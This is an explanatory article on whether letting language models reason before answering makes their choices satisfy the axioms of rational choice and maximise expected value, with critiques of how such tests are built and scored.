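# Does thinking before answering make language models more rational? Choice axioms and expected value

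## Rational choice axioms, expected value and thinking in language models

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Many recent models can answer a question at once or write out their reasoning first. When the question is a choice, such as whether to take a sure sum or a gamble, the two ways of answering can lead to different choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) reported that written reasoning made models comply better with the axioms of rational choice. They also reported a separate finding, based on a different standard, that written reasoning pushed models toward the option with the highest expected value.

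Both standards come from the theory of choice under risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities. The theory treats options as lotteries, or gambles, which give each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure $9 counts as a lottery with a single outcome. The expected value of a lottery over money is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a ticket that pays $20 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × $20 + 0.5 × $0 = $10.

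### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. Here A ≽ B means that the chooser finds A at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that they strictly prefer A, and A ~ B means that they are indifferent. The lottery pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Textbooks differ in how they state the conditions. The list below mostly follows *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, by the philosopher Stefánsson, but it states independence in the two-way form that the economist Li gives as the classical one in *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025).

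- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Offered tea or coffee, a person can name the one she would rather have, or reply that she does not mind.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some p strictly between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1−p)C ~ B. A commuter who prefers a lift to the bus, and the bus to walking, would find some chance of the lift (with the walk otherwise) exactly as good as the bus for certain.
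- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0. If a coin toss decides whether the café opens, a person who prefers tea to coffee should still order tea in advance, since a closed café is the same either way.

Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom, that only the final probabilities matter, not how many stages of chance lead to them. Li's definition of a mixed lottery already includes this assumption, which is why most lists have only four axioms.

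Transitivity has the simplest defence. Suppose someone holds A, would swap it for B, would swap B for C, and yet prefers A to C by enough to pay for the swap back. After three trades she holds A again and is poorer, and a trader could repeat the cycle. The other axioms are more open to dispute. Against completeness, the economist Robert Aumann doubted in 1962 that rationality requires people to compare all possible lotteries, including ones that nobody will ever face. Language models often satisfy completeness almost by definition, because a prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" produces a preference for every pair. Against continuity, many people say that no odds would make them stake their life for £10, though Stefánsson points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a £10 note, which also carries a small risk of death. Independence has drawn the most criticism, chiefly through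 the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate it. Expected utility theory, which rests on these axioms, is still the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it has serious rivals.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to numbers. A chooser's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number (a utility) to each outcome, such that

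A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B), where EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes of A, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. EU is expected utility, the same sum as expected value but with each payoff replaced by how much the chooser values it. The utility function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so a + bu represents the same preferences as u for any a and any positive b.

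Utilities come from which options the chooser finds equally good. In Li's example, a traveller ranks Paris above Rome and Rome above a remote village. We can set the utility of Paris to 1 and the village to 0. Continuity implies that some lottery between Paris and the village is exactly as good to the traveller as Rome for certain. If that lottery gives a 0.7 chance of Paris, Rome has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace each prize in any lottery with an equally good lottery between Paris and the village. This reduces the original lottery to a single chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, and that chance is the original lottery's expected utility.

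A chooser can satisfy the axioms without calculating anything. Stefánsson stresses that the theorem only allows an observer to *represent* her as maximising expected utility; the utilities describe her preferences and need not match anything she recognises in herself. A language model could likewise obey all four axioms without multiplying payoffs by probabilities, although working out a number for each option is one obvious way to obey them.

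### Expected value and expected utility

The theorem does not restrict the shape of u, so a chooser can satisfy the axioms without maximizing expected money. Suppose the choice is between a sure $9 and a ticket that pays $20 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. A risk-neutral chooser, who ranks lotteries over money by expected value alone, prefers the ticket because its expected value is $10. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the payoff values the sure $9 at √9 = 3 and the ticket at 0.5 × √20 + 0.5 × √0 ≈ 2.24. She takes the $9, which gives up $1 of expected value but violates no axiom. Her certainty equivalent for the ticket, the sure amount she finds exactly as good, is $5, because √5 ≈ 2.24. She would therefore prefer the ticket to a sure $4 but not to a sure $6.

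Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, a translation of a Latin paper of 1738, imagined a very poor man with a ticket that yields 20,000 ducats or nothing with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed that each extra ducat adds utility in inverse proportion to its owner's wealth, which makes utility logarithmic. On that formula, the ticket holder should sell at 9,000 if the rest of his fortune is below 40,500 ducats, and keep the ticket if he is richer than that.

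Bernoulli also noted that the expected-value rule is approximately right when stakes are tiny relative to a person's wealth, so risk neutrality is arguably the sensible default for a $20 gamble. A result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Stefánsson reviews, supports this more strongly. Suppose that someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth. If she maximises the expected utility of her total wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount, however large. This result does not apply to the square-root chooser, because she assigns utilities to the gamble's payoffs rather than to her total wealth, and the theorem allows either. A language model has no wealth to compare the stake with, so the theory alone does not determine which utility curve would be right for it.

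Expected-value maximisation is the special case in which u is a straight line. Anyone who always picks the option with the higher expected value, and is indifferent when the options tie, obeys the axioms for money lotteries. But a chooser can also obey the axioms perfectly while repeatedly picking the option with the lower expected value. Nor does picking the higher expected value more often guarantee more consistent choices. Someone who picks it four times in five, and errs at random on the fifth, may collect more money than the square-root chooser while contradicting herself far more often.

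### Three things called reasoning

Papers on this subject use "reasoning" to mean prompted chain of thought, a thinking mode or a kind of model, and each of these supports a different comparison.

In prompted chain of thought, researchers ask the model to work through the problem in its reply, often with an explicit instruction such as "think step by step". They can do this with any conversational model. Comparing the same model with and without the instruction keeps the weights (the numbers fixed by training) constant, but it changes the prompt, and a change of wording alone can alter the model's choices.

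A thinking mode is a built-in setting in which the model writes its reasoning in a marked block before the answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a well-documented example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a flag that users can put in the prompt to turn thinking on or off. With thinking off, the reply opens with an empty thinking block, and a developer can force this by inserting the empty block. A user can also cap the number of reasoning tokens. When the model reaches the cap, the software stops the reasoning and inserts an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. The largest Qwen3 model scored 85.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with thinking on and 40.1% with it off.

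Even with thinking turned off, though, the model has been through reasoning training. Alibaba first trained the large Qwen3 models on long worked solutions in mathematics, code, logic and science, then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and only after that taught them to answer without thinking. The smaller models, including the 4-billion-parameter one on which Tak and colleagues concentrate their analysis of preferences, learned both modes from the outputs of larger ones. Comparing the two modes therefore measures the effect of writing out reasoning before choosing, but not any effect that reasoning training has already had on the immediate answers.

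Even comparing the same model with thinking on and off may not isolate the effect of thinking. The Qwen3 developers used somewhat different sampling settings for the two modes in their evaluations, so anyone who copies those settings changes the sampling as well as the thinking. There is also more than one way to turn thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about images and video, tested some models with both their ordinary thinking-off prompt and the thinking prompt with an empty thought. The models wrote no reasoning in either case, but they were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the empty thought. Of the 21 open models in that benchmark, 8 had no official thinking mode to turn on or off.

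A reasoning model, finally, is one that its developers trained to reason at length, usually on mathematics and code. It is naturally compared with a conversational model, which developers tuned for dialogue and which answers without an extended reasoning stage. The two models have different weights, and often differ in size, maker and date, so any of these could explain a gap between their choices. This comparison therefore gives the weakest evidence about the effect of the written reasoning itself, though it may give better evidence about the effects of training than switching reasoning on and off in a single model.

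A model that writes no reasoning can still compute intermediate steps in its layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It located neurons for "Texas", a step that the question leaves unstated. *All for One* (2025) studied mental arithmetic with three numbers and found that models solve it internally, at the last token before the answer. An easy gamble can require about the same amount of arithmetic, such as multiplying 0.5 by 20 and comparing the result with 9. So if thinking makes no difference to such a gamble, one possible reason is that the model had already worked out the expected value internally. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, some of the steps may follow the answer more than they produce it, because *How Far Ahead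 Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) suggests that on simple tasks a model's early internal states may already hold a coarse gist.

### Preferences as choice frequencies

A language model may choose differently when asked the same question twice, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software then draws one. Researchers therefore usually record a preference as the share of calls in which the model picks one option over the other. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of value systems in language models, does this with forced-choice prompts, which present two options and allow only "A" or "B" as a reply.

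The frequency depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks the gamble with probability 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds to 49 to 9, which raises the gamble's share to 84%. Temperature 2 takes the square root of the original odds, which lowers the share to about 60%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), and the share becomes 100%. The same leaning produces four different frequencies, so a frequency reported without its temperature is hard to interpret.

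That arithmetic covers a one-letter answer. When the model thinks first, chance also affects every token of its reasoning, so two runs can reason differently and reach different answers. For *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, Qian and He drew 64 answers per problem from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 on a set of mathematics problems. At least one of the 64 was right for 94.9% of the problems, but only 47.0% of all the answers were right.

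Researchers can also vary the question instead of repeating it. Tak and colleagues changed the wording of the prompt, the sure amount S, the prize G and its probability p, and recorded how often the model gambled at each difference in expected value, ΔEV = pG − S. They then fitted a curve,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(τΔEV + b)).

The parameter τ measures how sharply choices respond to expected value, and b measures any general lean toward gambling. In the $20 example, ΔEV is 1. With b at zero, a τ of 0.5 predicts that the model gambles 62% of the time, and a τ of 5 predicts 99%. The same kind of data yields a certainty equivalent, found by raising the sure amount until the model gambles in only half of the calls. For the ticket in that example, it would be $10 for a risk-neutral chooser and $5 for the square-root chooser. Tak and colleagues describe greedy decoding for their models, so repeating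 an identical prompt should add no information. A frequency of 70% then means that the model gambled in 70% of the prompt *variants*, which reflects sensitivity to wording and payoffs more than chance.

Option order is harder to fix, because a model may favour whichever option is in a certain position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. The rates may well differ for gambles. But a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that the bias is strongest when the two candidates are close in quality, and researchers need such near-ties to find a certainty equivalent.

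Repeating a question in the same order does not reduce position bias, and neither does changing the temperature. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied models that grade texts by picking a score from a list, and found that their bias toward certain positions in the list barely changed with temperature. An instruction to check step by step reduced the bias by only 8%, and an instruction to ignore the order reduced it by 1%. The usual remedy, used in *Utility Engineering*, is to ask in both orders and pool the counts. But pooling gives 50% both for a model that always answers "A" and for one that is indifferent between the options, so the result for each order should be reported alongside the pooled figure.

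### Why the question matters

People already consult models on decisions in law, healthcare and supply chains, as Tak and colleagues point out. They need advice that stays the same when the question is reworded. A model with cyclical preferences can recommend treatment A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the treatment a patient gets depends on which comparison came last. Whether the model should also maximise expected value depends on who is asking. A risk-neutral model would suit a firm that places the same small bet thousands of times, but it would give Bernoulli's poor man bad advice.

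Consistency matters even more to anyone who wants to predict what a model will do. If a model's choices fit a utility function, researchers can estimate that function from a modest number of choices and use it to predict choices between untested gambles. Otherwise, they have to test each new situation separately. Tak and colleagues conclude that deploying non-thinking models in economic or game-theoretic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". Social scientists who use models as stand-ins for human participants have a different worry, which is that people are often risk averse, so a model that reasons its way to expected value will predict their choices badly.

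## Why calculation should make choices consistent, and what a passed test shows

A model that writes out its reasoning can calculate a value for each gamble before choosing, and some models visibly do. Always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value satisfies all four axioms, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The proof assumes only that the chooser calculates correctly.

### One number per lottery

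The expected value of a lottery L is V(L) = p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ. Suppose the chooser ranks lotteries by V alone and is indifferent between lotteries with equal V.

- Completeness: of any two numbers, at least one is as large as the other.
- Transitivity: if V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(C), then V(A) ≥ V(C).
- Independence: V is linear in the probabilities, so V(pA + (1−p)C) = pV(A) + (1−p)V(C). Subtract the same expression for B and the C terms cancel, which leaves p(V(A) − V(B)). For any p above 0, this has the same sign as V(A) − V(B).
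- Continuity: if V(A) > V(B) > V(C), solve pV(A) + (1−p)V(C) = V(B). The answer, p = (V(B) − V(C)) / (V(A) − V(C)), lies strictly between 0 and 1. For a sure $20, a sure $9 and nothing, p is 0.45.

The same steps work with utilities in place of payoffs. Completeness and transitivity require much less. Any rule that gives each option one fixed number satisfies them, even a rule that scores each option only by its best prize. Someone using that rule prefers a half chance of $20 to a sure $9, but becomes indifferent once both are mixed with the same chance of $30, which violates independence. So a model that becomes transitive when it thinks, but still violates independence, may be using a fixed score that is neither expected value nor expected utility.

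Computing V for a gamble with two stated prizes takes only a couple of multiplications, but other objectives are far harder to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a 2022 result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no tractable procedure produces choices that comply with the axioms. An agent with such a function has to either maximise it only approximately, or comply with the axioms and fail to maximise it even approximately. The case for calculation is therefore strongest for gambles with a few stated numbers.

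### Errors in the sums

Models and people both make calculation errors. For example, a chooser might face three options worth 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2, two at a time. In each choice, the chooser estimates both values afresh, with a new normally distributed error in each estimate, and picks the option with the higher estimate. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71. The chooser then picks the better option 56% of the time when the two are 0.1 apart and 61% of the time when they are 0.2 apart. The three choices form a cycle if each option is picked exactly once. A cycle can run in either direction, so its total probability is 0.556 × 0.556 × 0.389 + 0.444 × 0.444 × 0.611 ≈ 0.24.

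| Standard deviation of each error | Better option chosen, 0.1 apart | Better option chosen, 0.2 apart | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips instead of estimates | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 61% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 99.8% | 0.8% |

Only the accuracy changes between the last three rows, so better arithmetic alone can remove nearly all the cycles. Because the payoffs come from the prompt, a model could avoid cycles this way without having stable values of its own, and its consistency might disappear if the options had no numbers.

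The number of cycles also depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options' values. With options worth 10, 15 and 20, even the chooser with a standard deviation of 0.5 would almost never produce a cycle. The number also depends on whether the errors change from one choice to the next. A model that misreads the third option as 9.9 every time always ranks it last, which is wrong but transitive. Thinking could therefore reduce cycles either by making estimates more accurate or by making the same mistake more consistent. To tell which, a researcher has to check the choices against the true values as well as against each other.

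Randomness can also enter after the evaluation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats a model's token probabilities as a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed utility plus noise. If so, lowering the sampling temperature would also remove cycles, even without thinking.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that predicts the next word is guaranteed to have intransitive preferences when someone prompts it to choose between actions. Even if he is right, his argument sets no minimum on how often the violations occur. The chooser in the last row of the table is not ideally rational either, but a test with 50 such triples would have about a two-in-three chance of finding no cycle.

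### Risk neutrality at small stakes

Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning moves models toward the option with the higher expected value. This is an improvement only if risk neutrality is the right attitude to these gambles. For small gambles, the best argument for risk neutrality is still Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000 in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*.

Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth. For her, gaining $11 adds no more utility than losing $10 takes away. If each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a dollar added when she is $11 richer is worth at most 10/11 as much as one added when she is $10 poorer. The value of an extra dollar therefore falls by at least 9% over every $21 increase in wealth. These declines compound, so after a $1,050 increase, an extra dollar is worth less than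 1% of what it was worth at the start.

The series adds up to 21 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231, so an unlimited fortune is worth no more to her than $231 would be if every dollar kept its present value. Each dollar she loses hurts more than the last, and by this rough estimate a loss of $170 already outweighs any gain. Rabin's tighter bounds lower that figure to $100, so she must refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount.

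Hardly anyone would defend that refusal, so under expected utility theory, anyone who judges gambles by their effect on total wealth should be nearly risk neutral when the stakes are small.

The square-root chooser escapes this conclusion because she looks only at the gamble's payoffs, but her choices then depend on how those payoffs are described. She took a sure $9 over the $20 ticket. If she is first given $1,000 and the same choice is described in totals, as a sure $1,009 or an even chance of $1,000 or $1,020, she gambles, because the square root of 1,009 is about 31.765 and the gamble's expected utility is about 31.780. She violates no axiom, since the theorem allows "a gain of $9" and "a total of $1,009" to be different outcomes. But for a model that people consult for advice, this is close to the sensitivity to wording that consistency was supposed to remove.

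### Buchak's defence of risk-sensitive choice

The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects the assumption that a rational person must weight outcomes by their probabilities alone. In her theory, a gamble between a worse and a better prize is worth

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the probability of the better prize and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. Setting r(p) = p gives back expected utility. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the minimum.

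With that function and utility equal to money, the half chance of $20 is worth 0.25 × $20 = $5, so this person prefers a sure $6. If each option is then mixed with an even chance of $20, the sure $6 becomes an even chance of $6 or $20, worth 6 + 0.25 × 14 = $9.50. The half chance of $20 becomes a 75% chance of $20, worth 0.5625 × 20 = $11.25. Her preference has flipped, which violates independence, even though she gives each gamble a single value and could calculate it without error. She would therefore fail a test of independence because of her attitude to risk, however carefully she reasoned.

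Buchak argues that people can reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as its minimum and its spread, which expected utility ignores because it values each outcome separately. On this view, how far to accept a worse minimum for a chance of something better is up to the person, just as her utilities are. The argument is good for a choice that someone faces once, but it gets weaker when the choice is repeated. For r(p) = p², the value of a gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. A bundle of 100 independent tickets, each a half chance of $20, is then worth about $944, so our cautious chooser would take the bundle over a sure $900, although she would turn down each single ticket for a sure $9. When a model answers the same question for thousands of people, each of them usually bears only their own result, whereas she would receive the total from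 the bundle.

Her attitude also seems to avoid the problem Rabin identified. She rejects a 50-50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11, but accepts any 50-50 bet in which the gain is more than three times the loss, whatever the size. This may not hold in general, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to a broad range of theories that drop expected utility.

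### Whether violating the axioms costs anything

Many writers on AI defend the axioms by pointing to the losses that come from breaking them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with someone who prefers pineapple to mushrooms on a pizza, mushrooms to onions, and onions to pineapple, and asks what is wrong with that apart from its failure to fit a formula. The usual answer is that such preferences can lead an agent to follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. According to this argument, "coherence theorems" prove that any agent whose choices do not maximise some expected utility is liable to follow such strategies.

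In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the theorems people cite for this claim and found that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects the axioms to a utility function but does not involve losses. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses but constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies but assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, like the trading cycle against intransitive preferences, which need further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

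Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. A trader might then get her to swap the egg for the album, and the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dollar. She can avoid this by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, this policy never makes her act against a preference.

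One commenter on the essay objected that its title is wrong, because the theorems are real and plainly bear on coherence. Thornley replied that even under a looser definition of "coherence theorem", the argument about dominated strategies still lacks its first premise. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still uses the term in the looser sense, presenting von Neumann and Morgenstern's result as the classical coherence theorem. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a capable, useful system with incomplete preferences, and pointed out that a powerful system might break the axioms only in some case that never arises. The point about violations is fair in practice, but it makes exact compliance less important, which is close to Thornley's own conclusion.

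The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a more technical reply in his 2022 book, which gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His argument for completeness relies on the principle that only the options still open should affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley's policy violates this principle because it depends on what the agent has already declined, but Thornley sees no reason why an advanced AI should follow that principle. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they depend on this dispute too.

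Thornley seems to be right about the theorems, but a language model that gets each question in a new conversation can't follow the policy unless a developer supplies a record of what it turned down before. Forced choices also hide preferential gaps, because a model with a gap might split its answers as evenly as an indifferent one. Researchers could tell the two apart by adding a dollar to one option. A chooser that calculates expected value has no gaps between pure money gambles, since one extra cent breaks any tie.

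The use of these theorems to defend the axioms also has critics outside the AI debate. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that such theorems cannot justify the rule that we should act as expected utility maximisers.

### Fitting a utility function to past choices

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains what follows when a model passes every test of the axioms in an experiment. If the tests cover everything that the axioms imply for a finite set of choices, the model's choices fit some well-defined objective, and no further test of the same data can show that the model is irrational. Such tests are easy to run on a model because researchers don't need an answer key. But a pass does not reveal which objective the model has, because many different utility functions may fit the same choices. Some axioms, such as continuity,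 also have no content for a finite collection of options, so an experiment needs extra assumptions to test them.

A small test is easy to pass by luck. If a coin flip decides each pairwise choice, the choices among three options are transitive 75% of the time. With five options and all ten pairs compared, this falls to 12%, and with ten options to about one in ten million. A transitivity score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many options were ranked together.

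Another objection is that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices after the fact. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) credits this objection to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, in *Duty and knowledge* (2014). Taken literally, it seems too strong, because no set of scores for three pizzas reproduces a cycle among them. It becomes true if the outcomes can be redescribed, so that "onions when pineapple was available" and "onions when mushrooms were available" get separate scores. In the extreme case, described in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is coherent for an agent that values exactly that history above all others. The axioms can therefore rule out choices only if the descriptions are fixed in advance. The square-root chooser violates them so little because gains and totals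 are counted as different outcomes.

For Ajayi and colleagues, the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. Predicting choices that researchers left out of the fitting partly tests this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four areas, including religion and public policy, and predicted the held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The models also passed its transitivity checks. Even so, the paper reports a gap between these utilities and what the models did in its behavioural experiments. The held-out questions were still pairwise choices, so predicting them accurately showed only that the models answered that kind of question consistently.

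### Practice and introspection in people

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, measured how people's consistency changes with practice. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 choice problems built from seven money lotteries. Each person saw every problem five times, without feedback, and could postpone a choice for a small fee. Between the first round and the last, the share whose choices fitted expected utility rose from 24% to 40%. The share violating transitivity fell from 25% to 12%. The share violating independence fell less, from 32% to 25% (p = 0.060), and the share who postponed at least one choice stayed at 15 to 16%.

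The independence test used two lotteries worth £12 each on average, then mixed each with an even chance of nothing, which reduced their average value to £6. A participant who worked out the expected values would have found a tie both times, and could have failed the test by breaking the two ties differently. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the difficulty of these choices partly explains the slow progress.

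Consistency did not lead people to maximize expected value. Allowing for indifference, 53 participants made choices that fitted expected utility across all 75 decisions, and 52 of them were risk averse. Average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1 as choices became more consistent, so the improvement did not come from thinking longer about each choice. People may have settled on a rule early and then applied it. But those who learned to be consistent scored higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who did not.

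Asking people to reflect can make their choices worse. In 1991 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with expert ratings than students who simply tasted. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people asked for reasons choose ones that are easy to put into words, then shift their preferences to match. Agreement with experts is a different standard from the axioms, and the preferences of the students who gave reasons may still have been transitive. But the jams had no payoffs or probabilities to multiply, so the students had to base their reasons on something other than calculation.

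## The four axioms tested with thinking on and off

Tak and colleagues wrote questions for each axiom and gave them to open models from three families. They found that the models complied better with the axioms when thinking first.

The best-controlled comparison switches thinking on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both modes used greedy decoding, so different sampling settings cannot explain the gap. For Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, the comparison is between a 7-billion-parameter model trained to think and an instruction-tuned version, which differ in training as well as in written reasoning. The remaining models, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, have no thinking version. The evidence for an effect of thinking itself therefore comes from two models from one developer.

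### How the researchers scored each axiom

The sample questions offer two options and ask for "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

- Completeness: the model gets each question twice, with the options swapped. One question is "Option A: you receive $100 today. Option B: you receive $105 tomorrow." The model passes if it picks the same option both times. It fails if it replies that it cannot decide, or if its choice changes with the order.
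- Transitivity: the model makes all three pairwise choices among three options, and fails if they form a cycle. One triple asks whether it is morally better to "tell a lie that saves one person's life", to "tell the truth, which results in a person's death", or to "remain silent", which also results in a death.
- Continuity: the model chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery, "with p% chance, you receive $30; with (1-p)% chance, you receive $10". The researchers raise p from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 and look for a single point where the preference switches. Extra switches lower the score.
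- Independence: the model compares two lotteries, then compares them again after the researchers have mixed each with the same third lottery. It fails if its preference reverses. In the sample question, option A is "with 67% chance, you receive $30; with 33% chance, you receive $10", and option B has $20 in place of the $30.

An overall score gives the share of cases in which the model complied. Tak and colleagues chart the rates for each model and axiom. They report that the thinking models did consistently better, but they do not quantify the gap in the text or give the number of questions per axiom in their description of the tests. They write that the non-thinking models "often fail to satisfy even basic rationality requirements".

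### Position bias in the scores

One way to judge these tests is to consider how a model with no preferences would do. It might choose between "A" and "B" at random, or always answer "A".

| Axiom | Chance of passing by coin flips | Result of always answering "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 50% | Fails |
| Transitivity | 75% | Passes the sample triple |
| Continuity | About 1 in 100,000 | Never switches |
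| Independence | 50% | Passes if the options keep their order |

So the same position bias that ruins a completeness score can produce a perfect transitivity score. In the moral triple, a model that always answers "A" ranks the lie above silence and silence above the truth, which is a consistent ranking. The triple is also easy to pass because any model that prefers the life-saving lie to both alternatives will pass, however it compares silence with the truth.

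The completeness score combines two different faults, refusing to compare the options and following their order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measured these separately, using the probabilities that models gave to a one-letter answer with no written reasoning. Qwen3-8B put practically all its probability on the letters offered, so its completeness score in that paper was 1.000. But when the two options were the same portfolio, its answer depended almost entirely on position. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, and Qwen3-8B scored only 0.014 out of 1 for treating the options alike.

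Once the researchers had corrected for position by asking in both orders, Qwen3-8B scored 0.957 on transitivity and 1.000 on continuity, still without reasoning. The two Llama 3.1 models that Tak and colleagues also tested scored 0.994 and 1.000 on transitivity, and both scored 1.000 on continuity. (The paper's "independence" score is about a different condition, whether adding a clearly worse third option changes the odds between the first two.)

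These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that non-thinking models fail basic requirements. The questions were different in that they described portfolios by average return and spread, and the continuity score measured whether the odds moved smoothly as a portfolio changed. Still, some of the failures Tak and colleagues found may well be due to position bias. Thinking could reduce that bias without making the underlying preferences more coherent.

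Thinking might also improve the completeness score by producing more answers of "Indifferent". Tak and colleagues print Qwen3-8B's reasoning about a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The model calculates that at a realistic interest rate $100 would grow to only $100.05 by tomorrow, which favours waiting. It then wavers over the missing interest rate and answers "Indifferent". This looks more like a preferential gap, which violates completeness, than like indifference. Yet the test would count the answer as consistent if the model repeated it with the options swapped, and it does not check whether an extra dollar would break the tie.

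### Questions that prescribe the answer

The sample prompts for continuity and independence include the sentence "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." Tak and colleagues explain that they need options with a known order to construct valid mixtures. But the instruction also determines what the model should choose. In the continuity test, the lottery is worth 10 + 0.2p dollars on average, so a model that follows the instruction should take the sure $20 when p is below 50 and the lottery when p is above 50. A model that follows the instruction without errors will pass both tests, whatever it would have preferred otherwise.

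This kind of instruction can change how models choose. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) told models to think of themselves as rational investors who decide by expected utility, and the models' answers became modestly more rational. A fair test of whether thinking itself produces compliance with the axioms would also ask the continuity and independence questions without the instruction.

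A model can pass the continuity test without doing the arithmetic correctly, because the test only requires it to switch once, at any value of p. A model that switched at p = 70 would pass, even though it would give up money it was instructed to pursue.

The test also cannot detect every violation of continuity. Suppose someone with a sure $20 on offer refuses any lottery that could leave her with $10, however unlikely that is. She violates continuity, because no lottery with some chance of both $30 and $10 is exactly as good to her as the $20. In the test she takes the $20 up to p = 95 and the certain $30 at p = 100, so she passes because she switches only once.

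A model that switches back and forth makes a different mistake. If it accepts the lottery at p = 40 and rejects it at p = 60, then by transitivity it ranks the lottery with the smaller chance of $30 at least as high as the one with the larger chance. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every respect and better in some, so this ranking violates dominance.

In the sample question for independence, one option also dominates the other. Both pay $10 with probability 0.33, and otherwise the first pays $30 and the second $20. Anyone who prefers $30 to $20 should choose the first, even if they reject the independence axiom. Buchak's cautious chooser with r(p) = p², who violated independence in the earlier example, passes too, because she values the two options at about $19.0 and $14.5.

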